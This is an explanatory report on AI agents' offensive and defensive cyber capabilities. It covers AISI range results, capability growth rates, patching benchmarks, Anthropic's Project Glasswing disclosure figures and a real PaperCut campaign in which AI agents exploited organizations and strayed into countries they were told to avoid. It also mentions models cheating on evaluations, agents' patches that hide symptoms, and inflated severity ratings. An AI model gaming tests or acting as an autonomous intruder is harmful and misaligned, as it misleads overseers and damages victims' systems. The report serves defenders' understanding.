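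Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office systems and never reached the industrial part. A later version of the model finished both ranges.

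| Range | Published (2026) | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
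| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for small differences to mean much. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better on The Last Ones by chance almost one time in five. The table is stronger evidence that several models could take over a weakly defended network by mid-2026 than that any one of them was best. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions skeptics' similar point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it also strengthens the evidence for a general rise in ability, because two companies reached similar results within weeks of each other.

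Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the agent to find in earlier ranges, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that this one had no planted route. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run; a fault in the computing equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

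*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing on the test, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. If a skilled intruder's time cost $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of it.

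Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news reports compare the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. The time spent building the range doesn't show how long human attackers would take to break into it.

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so members of the public who give the released version the same task should expect refusals. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to vetted security specialists. The test range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

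The setup error is the most serious of these limits. Because the agents started partly inside, nobody knows whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Agents in The Last Ones also started inside, so none of the successes in the table includes initial access.

All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were also on the same network, Zero Energy. A model with a true success rate of 78% there would win all twelve runs only about one time in twenty, so Astra is clearly reliable on that network. More runs there would not show how many other well-run networks it could take over.

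The result does matter for OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", if the model can do either of two things without human help: develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy runs evidence of the second ability. It describes the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Irregular's Elite challenges are closer to the first ability, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of them.

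### How fast the scores are rising

AISI tracks progress by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

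In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The research group METR measures software engineering rather than hacking, and its data imply 4.2 months.

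If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Small differences in the doubling time compound quickly. AISI's estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

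The models of April 2026 were well above even the faster trend. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 4.7 months takes about 23 months to reach eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview appeared roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time for such tasks. AISI says it is unclear whether the new models are a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

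AISI's tasks are now too short to settle the question. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. RAND's exploit developers took a median of 22 days per exploit, or 176 hours if they worked eight hours a day, which is almost fifteen times as long. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect score on AISI's tasks without having done anything that takes as long as developing a typical zero-day exploit.

The scores may also be too low, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It does this to keep old and new models comparable, and says that without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. It allows 100 million tokens on the cyber ranges but expects that models would do better with more. Its later experiments in several fields confirmed that fixed budgets can understate what agents can do. An attacker can keep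 paying for more tokens for as long as the target seems worth it.

Cheating could inflate the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the answer through a shortcut in the test has not shown that it could break into other systems. Cheating seems unlikely to explain the whole trend, since separate groups with different tasks have found similar growth, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between models.

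### How long defenders keep a head start

The strongest models are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. It can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. These measures can't reliably control an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it later.

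Defenders' head start therefore lasts at most until an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from AISI's shorter tasks, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the ranges less for measuring the lag because it has so few of them.

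The lag is an upper limit on the head start for defenders who get access only when the closed model is released. Attackers might get the same abilities earlier by stealing a closed model or getting around its safeguards, and some governments may have strong models of their own. Giving defenders access before the release lengthens their head start.

Defenders also need much of that time to fix the flaws they find. If a vendor spends two months searching its code with a new model and writing patches, and its customers take another two months to install them, that already uses up the shorter estimate of the lag. The Qualys data showed that many customers take longer.

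The Last Ones is one example of how short the lead can be. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed, and Moonshot later published the weights. An open-weight model had therefore matched the first success in less than four months, though it was less reliable. Leading US models were still ahead in writing full exploits, having solved 20 of 41 tasks when Kimi K3 had solved none.

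The same lag also produces a larger gap in ability when the best models improve faster. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a closed model that is 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. With a doubling time of 8 months, it could handle tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. The lag in months could therefore shrink without narrowing the gap in ability.

If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, should appear between January and April 2027. This projection is a rough guide at best, because AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. The projection also assumes that Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models, keep publishing them.

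An open-weight model that is good enough for the task may also be far cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is less capable, and did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. But on tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with thousands of easy targets might well prefer the weaker model.

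### Detection, unfamiliar targets and the rest of the attack

None of AISI's published range results includes a defender who tries to stop the attack. In The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without penalty. The tests therefore can't show how often the same agents would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

Speed should help an attacking agent avoid detection. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an intruder who needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would finish unseen 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, that rises to 45%. This assumes that working faster doesn't make an intruder easier to notice, which may be wrong, because an agent that tries many things in a short time could set off more alarms per hour. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its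 ranges. Until then, contests between attacking and defending agents and reports of real campaigns are better evidence about detection.

Attackers may also know less about a real target. In most exploit tests the agent knows which program to attack, has a copy of it and often has the source code. A criminal trying to break into a particular company may not know what software it runs, and can't rehearse on its network. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so the agent has less to search through but also fewer ways in, such as an employee who gives away a password.

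Finally, the tests stop when the agent controls the network, which is when many attackers start to earn money. GPT-6.2 Astra could replace much of the skilled labor in the middle of an attack for $168, but a ransomware group would still have to get its victims to pay, and a spy would have to stay hidden for months.

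## AI agents that find and repair flaws: tests and results in use

The skills that let an agent break into a network can also help a vendor find and repair flaws in its own code. Agents are now good at finding and confirming flaws but much less reliable at repairing them.

### From a suspicion to an accepted patch

Suppose the maker of the invented file-transfer server runs an agent on its code. The agent lists places that look unsafe and, for each one, tries to build an input that makes the program misbehave. If it succeeds, the agent writes a patch, tests it and sends it to the maintainer, the person responsible for that code.

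| Step | Usual check | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Find a suspected flaw | Try to trigger it | Low if the attempt works, high if it doesn't |
| Confirm the flaw | Run the triggering input again | Low |
| Close the flaw | Run that input on the patched program | Low for that input, high for all the others |
| Break nothing else | Run the program's own tests | Low for what the tests cover, high for the rest |
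| Get the patch accepted | The maintainer reads it | High, because it takes an expert's time |

An input that crashes a server is close to proof of a flaw, and anyone can rerun it in seconds. Patches are harder to judge. A failed test probably means the patch is bad, but a patch may pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some of the inputs that users and attackers could send.

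*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a November 2026 review by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, found that agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help by October 2025. Open-weight models matched them within months at finding and confirming flaws. Of the three tasks, the review treats only patching as mainly serving defenders. It found the fewest measurements for patching and checking patches.

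### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of both finding and repairing flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source programs, in which the organizers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

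CyberScoop and others reported at the time that the systems had found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%, based on a total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the percentages to 86% and 68%. These figures combine the results of all seven systems, so individual systems may not have done as well.

A separate study of the contest, also titled *SoK*, suggests that many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. In its tests, fuzzing alone, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes, found 34 of the 63 flaws when aimed at the right parts of each program. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Language models helped most when a recent code change pointed to the flaw or when an input had to follow a complicated format.

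The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and the contest study later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12. Of DARPA's 18, the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs, according to CyberScoop.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

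The contest study also gave two simpler agents an input that triggered each planted flaw and asked them for patches. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. Claude Code's work cost about $120 in model fees, while the experts' review took a person-week, or about 45 minutes per flaw if that week was 40 hours. Most of the cost was therefore in the expert review.

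Some of the bad patches hid the symptom. For an infinite loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did for ordinary users. One patch to a video program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of the picture.

The best finalists did better, with 16% to 21% of their submitted patches wrong. One team submitted no wrong patches, probably in part because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and filtered its patches strictly. Stricter filtering makes the submitted patches more reliable, but it can leave more flaws unpatched.

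Agents have improved since then, but the same weakness remains. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an older benchmark, which checks a patch against only one crashing input. The researchers then built a harder benchmark of 213 tasks and tested 11 agents on it.

| What a patch had to pass | Pass rate of the top three agents |
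|---|---|
| The one input known to cause the crash | Over 97% |
| Several related attack inputs | 75–82% |
| The attack inputs and checks of normal behavior | About half |

An agent's patch for a flaw in a version of the programming language Ruby passed the first of these checks but failed the others. Ruby translates a program into simpler instructions before running them. The translator sometimes packed the instructions wrongly, which caused a crash later, when another part of Ruby tried to read them. The human developer corrected the translator. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped that crash but left similar ones possible elsewhere. With the agent's patch, some inputs that did not crash the program still gave wrong results.

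Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents should solve more than half of an ordinary mix. In the older benchmark, the developers' fix was outside the code involved in the crash for only 92 tasks. But more spending doesn't seem to solve the difficult cases. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks, and their scores stopped improving well before they had used up a budget five times the usual one.

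Agents may also do well on older benchmarks by repeating fixes that their models saw in training. On average, a quarter of the agents' patches in the older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. Fewer may have been memorized, since programmers who notice the same missing check often write nearly the same line.

People write incomplete patches too. In an earlier study that the NIST review cites, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. That is well below even the best finalists' 16% to 21%, but the human fixes had already been through whatever review their projects required, and the 7% doesn't include fixes that broke something else. A fairer comparison would use agents' patches that a maintainer had reviewed.

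### Keeping the service running

Even a correct patch can do harm if installing it interrupts a service people depend on. In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*) tested this by having agents attack and defend at the same time. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box. In every match, two teams received identical vulnerable servers, and each team had one agent to defend its server and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

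| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and the services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded about twice as often as attackers when they only had to patch a flaw. They no longer succeeded more often when they also had to keep their services running. This requirement matters because switching off a server protects it, but a hospital or bank needs the server to work. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available.

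The strict uptime rule counted brief interruptions that an agent later repaired, as well as outages the patch didn't cause, such as when an agent broke the remote login settings. Companies can often test a patch on a copy of the server and install it at night, but the 15-minute matches left little time for that. The matches are closer to emergency patching during an attack than to routine maintenance.

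The requirement to keep every intruder out is harder to interpret. A defender could meet it because the attacking agent was incompetent, or fail because the attacker got in before the patch was ready. It also holds defenders to a higher standard than attackers, who only had to gain some access. Teams won only three matches by capturing flags, the files that prove deeper control of a server, and only one team took complete control. If attackers had needed this deeper control to count as successful, their success rate would have been much lower.

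Other conditions favored defenders, whose agents started with an administrator's password while the attackers had only a network address. With 46 teams, the margins of error are wide, so the success rate could be anywhere from roughly 17% to 43% for breaking in and 14% to 38% for patching while keeping the services running. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates, but that doesn't show they are equal. Their result is good evidence that the choice of measure can decide which side seems to be winning, but weak evidence about today's agents, which are far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.

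### The surge in disclosures

The most visible change in use is that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, according to Google's records. The NIST review of a decade of public records found a similar surge and a growing share of flaws rated high or critical in severity.

Reports of severe flaws that had survived for at least ten years in widely used code became several times more common. This suggests that agents are still working through a large stock of flaws that human researchers missed, since such reports should become rarer if flaws were running out. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, more searching by both sides can still help attackers at this stage.

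Public records can't show how much of the surge in new CVEs came from AI. VulnCheck combined its list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from researchers at Berkeley and found 1,061 AI-credited flaws by mid-2026. VulnCheck's ratios imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of the year, about 11,000 more than in the previous six months. Even if all 1,061 flaws came from the first half of 2026, they would make up less than a tenth of the increase. The real share is probably higher, because many researchers don't say which tools they used. Google also thinks public data undercount AI's discoveries.

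### Project Glasswing's numbers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a large AI search for flaws. It gave companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the scan had turned up 23,019 possible flaws, most of which had not yet been checked.

By July, VulnCheck had traced 126 of the findings to published CVEs, and only one of those to an attack. The 23,000 were unchecked suspicions, while the 126 had been confirmed, reported and published, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that the project failed. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without asking for a CVE number.

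*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how far the reports had progressed by May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the figures on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
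| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, and the number of known patches by about 3 a day. The share of reports patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number in *Project Glasswing* (2026): maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and the people receiving the reports already had too much to do.

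The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days ended long ago. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports. Some of the other flaws may have been patched without an announcement. Overload among maintainers is still a likely explanation, and Anthropic says some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic also says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take an average of two weeks to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers just those 75, it leaves out the slowest repairs. Jacobs found the same problem in companies' average patching times.

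Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Anthropic reports that customers of its security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Such companies have paid staff who know the code and can release fixes without negotiating with outsiders. This is Anthropic's own account of its products, and it doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 flaws. But it fits the idea that a shortage of people to review and release patches now holds defenders back more than difficulty finding flaws does.

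The NIST review found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. That is fairly good news for defenders, who had many more flaws to handle, but it also means that agents had not yet made repairs measurably faster. Records of finished disclosures may also understate repair times if they omit flaws that nobody has fixed.

### Reports that maintainers have to check

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports before Mythos Preview. To avoid sending them more, Anthropic pays six security firms to check its findings. Anthropic says that by November these firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. It says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose flaws.

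The 94.2% overstates how many reports a maintainer would find useful. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

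*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

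Garrity also doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate because the August ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That argument is weaker, because a withdrawn entry can be a false alarm, a duplicate of a known flaw, or an old entry that Anthropic replaced after editing the details. Garrity's objection that the ledger and the dashboard disagree is more serious, because the dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202. Anthropic has since lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of each other.

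False reports do the most harm when very few people can check them. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and needs one hour to check a report and four to repair a real flaw.

| Share of reports that are real | Hours to repair a real flaw | Flaws repaired a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | About 2.0 |
| 20%, as with curl | 4 | About 1.1 |
| 90%, with an agent's patch to review | 1 | About 4.7 |

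In this example, poor reports cut repairs by nearly half, and attaching a good patch to each report more than doubles them. An agent can therefore reduce a maintainer's overload or add to it, depending on how often its reports and patches are right. The one-hour review time assumes that the maintainer can quickly recognize a bad patch, which the contest results suggest is difficult.

### How dangerous the AI-found flaws are

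Google's analysts found that 50% of the flaws they considered likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Remote code execution is among the most valuable things an exploit can provide because it lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine over a network. But VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of its 1,061 AI-credited flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws.

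These results are consistent. Google's figure describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, while exploitation also depends on how easy the flaw is to use and how many machines have it. Google's risk ratings are based on more than the type of damage. Google rated 58% of the likely AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. The likely AI-found flaws were therefore less often rated low, but no more likely to be rated above medium, at about 3% of each group.

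The number of high-risk flaws disclosed each month rose from 131 in January to 350 in August because total disclosures rose, while the high-risk share stayed at about 3%, according to Woollacott. Google thinks the mix of flaws found by AI largely reflects which software researchers have their agents search. If the agents mostly search important server software, they will find more flaws that allow remote code execution, even if they are no better at finding that type than others.

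### What low exploitation says about defense

Low exploitation of AI-found flaws could mean that defenders are finding and fixing them before attackers can use them. VulnCheck thinks that, for now, giving defenders access to the strongest models is more likely to help defenders than attackers. Its 1.3% figure is weak support for that view.

The comparison with 1.4% is misleading, because that figure divides all newly exploited flaws, including those disclosed years ago, by the number of new CVEs. AI-credited flaws are mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. A closer comparison is the roughly 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. That is about 0.6% of the new CVEs, half the rate for AI-credited flaws, so the comparison gives no reason to think that AI-found flaws are unusually safe. The rate for AI-credited flaws may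 be higher because attackers had longer to exploit some of them, or because researchers chose important targets.

The result for Project Glasswing is even less informative. Attackers exploited one of its 126 published flaws, and at the ordinary rate of 1.4% they would have exploited one or two. Thousands of other findings were still secret or unconfirmed, so their absence from lists of exploited flaws is weak evidence of whether attackers would find them useful.

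A low exploitation rate also doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had disclosed the flaws. Finding a flaw first helps defenders if attackers would have found it anyway. Otherwise, the patch reveals a flaw that attackers can use against anyone slow to install it. Attackers did exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software that an AI system had found on its own. Mascellino reports that one group exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more groups followed within seven days. It is unknown whether any of them would have found it without the disclosure.

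The NIST review cites an estimate that other people independently rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden for five years. At that rate, others would have found about 254 of them. If one in ten of those people had used the flaw in an attack, disclosure would have prevented attacks on about 25 flaws. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers would exploit about 13 of the 1,000 after disclosure. By this rough calculation, defenders would be better off, particularly because customers could patch the 13 flaws, while the 25 would have had no patch.

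With a one-year horizon, however, disclosure would prevent attacks on only about 6 flaws while exposing 13. The result also depends on an invented assumption that one rediscovery in ten leads to an attack. Better AI agents should make rediscovery more common, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws quickly. They should also make it easier to turn patches into exploits, so each disclosure becomes more dangerous to customers who patch slowly.

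A fall in the number of zero-days would be stronger evidence that defenders are gaining, but Google's count has risen. Mosk found that the companies with early access to Mythos Preview had a lower share of exploited flaws but not a lower number. It may be too early for a fall, because most of Anthropic's candidate flaws have not reached a maintainer. Any attacker with a similar model could find some of the same flaws, and open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by only 4 to 7 months. As of November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

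## Reported attacks that used AI agents

A few attacks on real organizations are now public in enough detail to show how AI agents perform outside controlled tests. The best documented is a campaign in August and September 2026 against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage and charge for printing.

### The PaperCut campaign

The software company PaperCut warned customers on 27 August that attackers were already exploiting its software. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026), from a security firm that protects some of those customers, dates one break-in to 26 August. The attack combined two zero-day flaws. Neither company reports any sign that the first attackers used AI. In one early intrusion, the attacker entered nine commands over nearly 28 minutes (PaperCut, 2026), a pace that looks more like a person typing than an AI agent.

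The AI campaign began four days after the warning. GreyNoise, a firm that runs decoy machines across the internet, had been tracking one attacker's server since early July. On 31 August the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used the server to download PaperCut's advisory and the old and patched versions of the program. AI agents compared the versions, wrote exploits and tried them on a practice network. Meanwhile, the attacker built lists of PaperCut servers on the internet. The first break-in at a real organization, in Australia, came 3 hours and 55 minutes after the campaign began.

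Putting GreyNoise's and PaperCut's records into one time zone shows how close together the two sides were.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patch |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Second emergency patch |
| 31 August, 14:45 | Attacker downloads the advisory and both versions |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organization |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Attacker has a domain administrator account there |
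| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |
| 10 September, 04:00 | PaperCut releases fully tested versions |

The mass campaign began about eight minutes after the third emergency patch was released. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) warns that the first two patches did not fully protect customers. An organization that installed each of them on the day it was released may still have been vulnerable when the agents attacked, though it is unclear how many victims had done so.

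Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracks ran version 23 or older, which PaperCut never patched. Their owners had to move to a newer version or cut the server off from the internet. The emergency patches for newer versions broke one method of logging in and some database connections. Patched servers also showed the same version number as unpatched ones, so PaperCut's security notice did not distinguish between them.

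CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 31 August. The last break-in that GreyNoise recorded was on 2 September, a day before agencies would have had to finish patching if CISA's new three-day deadline had already applied.

### Which delays the agents removed

This attacker's first victim came about 98 hours after PaperCut's first patch, but for roughly 95 of those hours the attacker had not started. Better agents could have shortened only the last four hours. An attacker who started as soon as the patch came out might have had a victim on the evening of 27 August.

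The agents' speed still mattered. By 10 September, most customers had patched their servers or put them behind a firewall, according to PaperCut, and reports of new break-ins had slowed considerably. If the exploit had taken ten days to write, the attacker would have found far fewer targets.

It is harder to say how long a person would have taken to do the same work. Huntress reproduced the whole attack on its own server. Rapid7 had described the flaws in technical detail by 28 August, and a public exploit module was available by 31 August, the day the campaign began. According to *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, from the security firm Blackpoint, the attacker searched for public exploit code at the outset and later used the module when the agents' own exploit was unreliable. The four hours therefore don't measure how quickly an agent can turn a patch into an exploit without help.

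At the start of the mass campaign, the attacker broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. At that rate, breaking into all 440 servers that GreyNoise counted would have taken about 17 minutes, but it took 31 hours. There were 78 break-ins in the first hour, and the rest came much more slowly as the agents worked through difficult targets and added new ones.

The 26 seconds are also weak evidence of AI's effect. Once attackers have a working exploit and a list of targets, ordinary software can attack hundreds of machines at the same time, as WannaCry did without any AI. Blackpoint describes the program that attacked up to 200 targets at once as conventional automation, and thinks AI mattered more in deciding what to do when an attack failed.

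There were plenty of failures to deal with. On 1 September the agents sorted 291 failed targets by cause:

| What happened | Targets |
|---|---|
| The exploit ran its course but the expected result never appeared | 161 |
| The attacker could run commands but could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server rejected a change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

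Each cause needed a different fix. The agents changed the attack program, retried the targets that the change might help, and kept notes so a later session could resume where they stopped. One fix to how the program connected to servers let it finish eight more targets. People can do this work, but it is tedious, and without agents a criminal with hundreds of half-finished break-ins might abandon the difficult ones. Blackpoint concludes that AI's strongest effect was to reduce the human effort behind a campaign that used familiar techniques.

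Two honest counts of success can differ because one may include every break-in and the other only completed attacks. The attacker had already broken into the 60 targets in the second row of the sorted list, but they count as failures there because the attacks were not completed.

GreyNoise found that several days passed between the break-in and the network takeover at some organizations because the attacker had not followed up. The hundreds of agents may have broken in faster than one operator could use the access, or perhaps the operator had a buyer in mind and saw no reason to hurry. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access.

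### Who was in control

The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The attacker connected it to Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a language model run commands and edit files. The attacker used none of OpenAI's own models, so the safeguards on those models did not apply. This attacker evidently did not need one of the strongest closed models, at least for flaws that others had already described publicly.

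The evidence that AI did the work is unusually direct. The attacker had left a directory of working files open to anyone on the internet, and Blackpoint found notes there that read like an assistant reporting on its tasks. One described "building the material dump requested by user". Another recorded that the user had interrupted a long scan, and it listed what to change before the next one.

Accounts of how independently the agents worked differ in emphasis. GreyNoise told a reporter that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Blackpoint writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both can be right, because agents might complete thousands of tasks alone while a person makes the few most important decisions, such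 as which flaw to use and when to launch. About 80 minutes into the work on the first afternoon, the software stopped and asked the attacker for permission to continue.

The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but they still broke into servers in eight of them. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 servers were in those eight countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise is uncertain why the agents did this.

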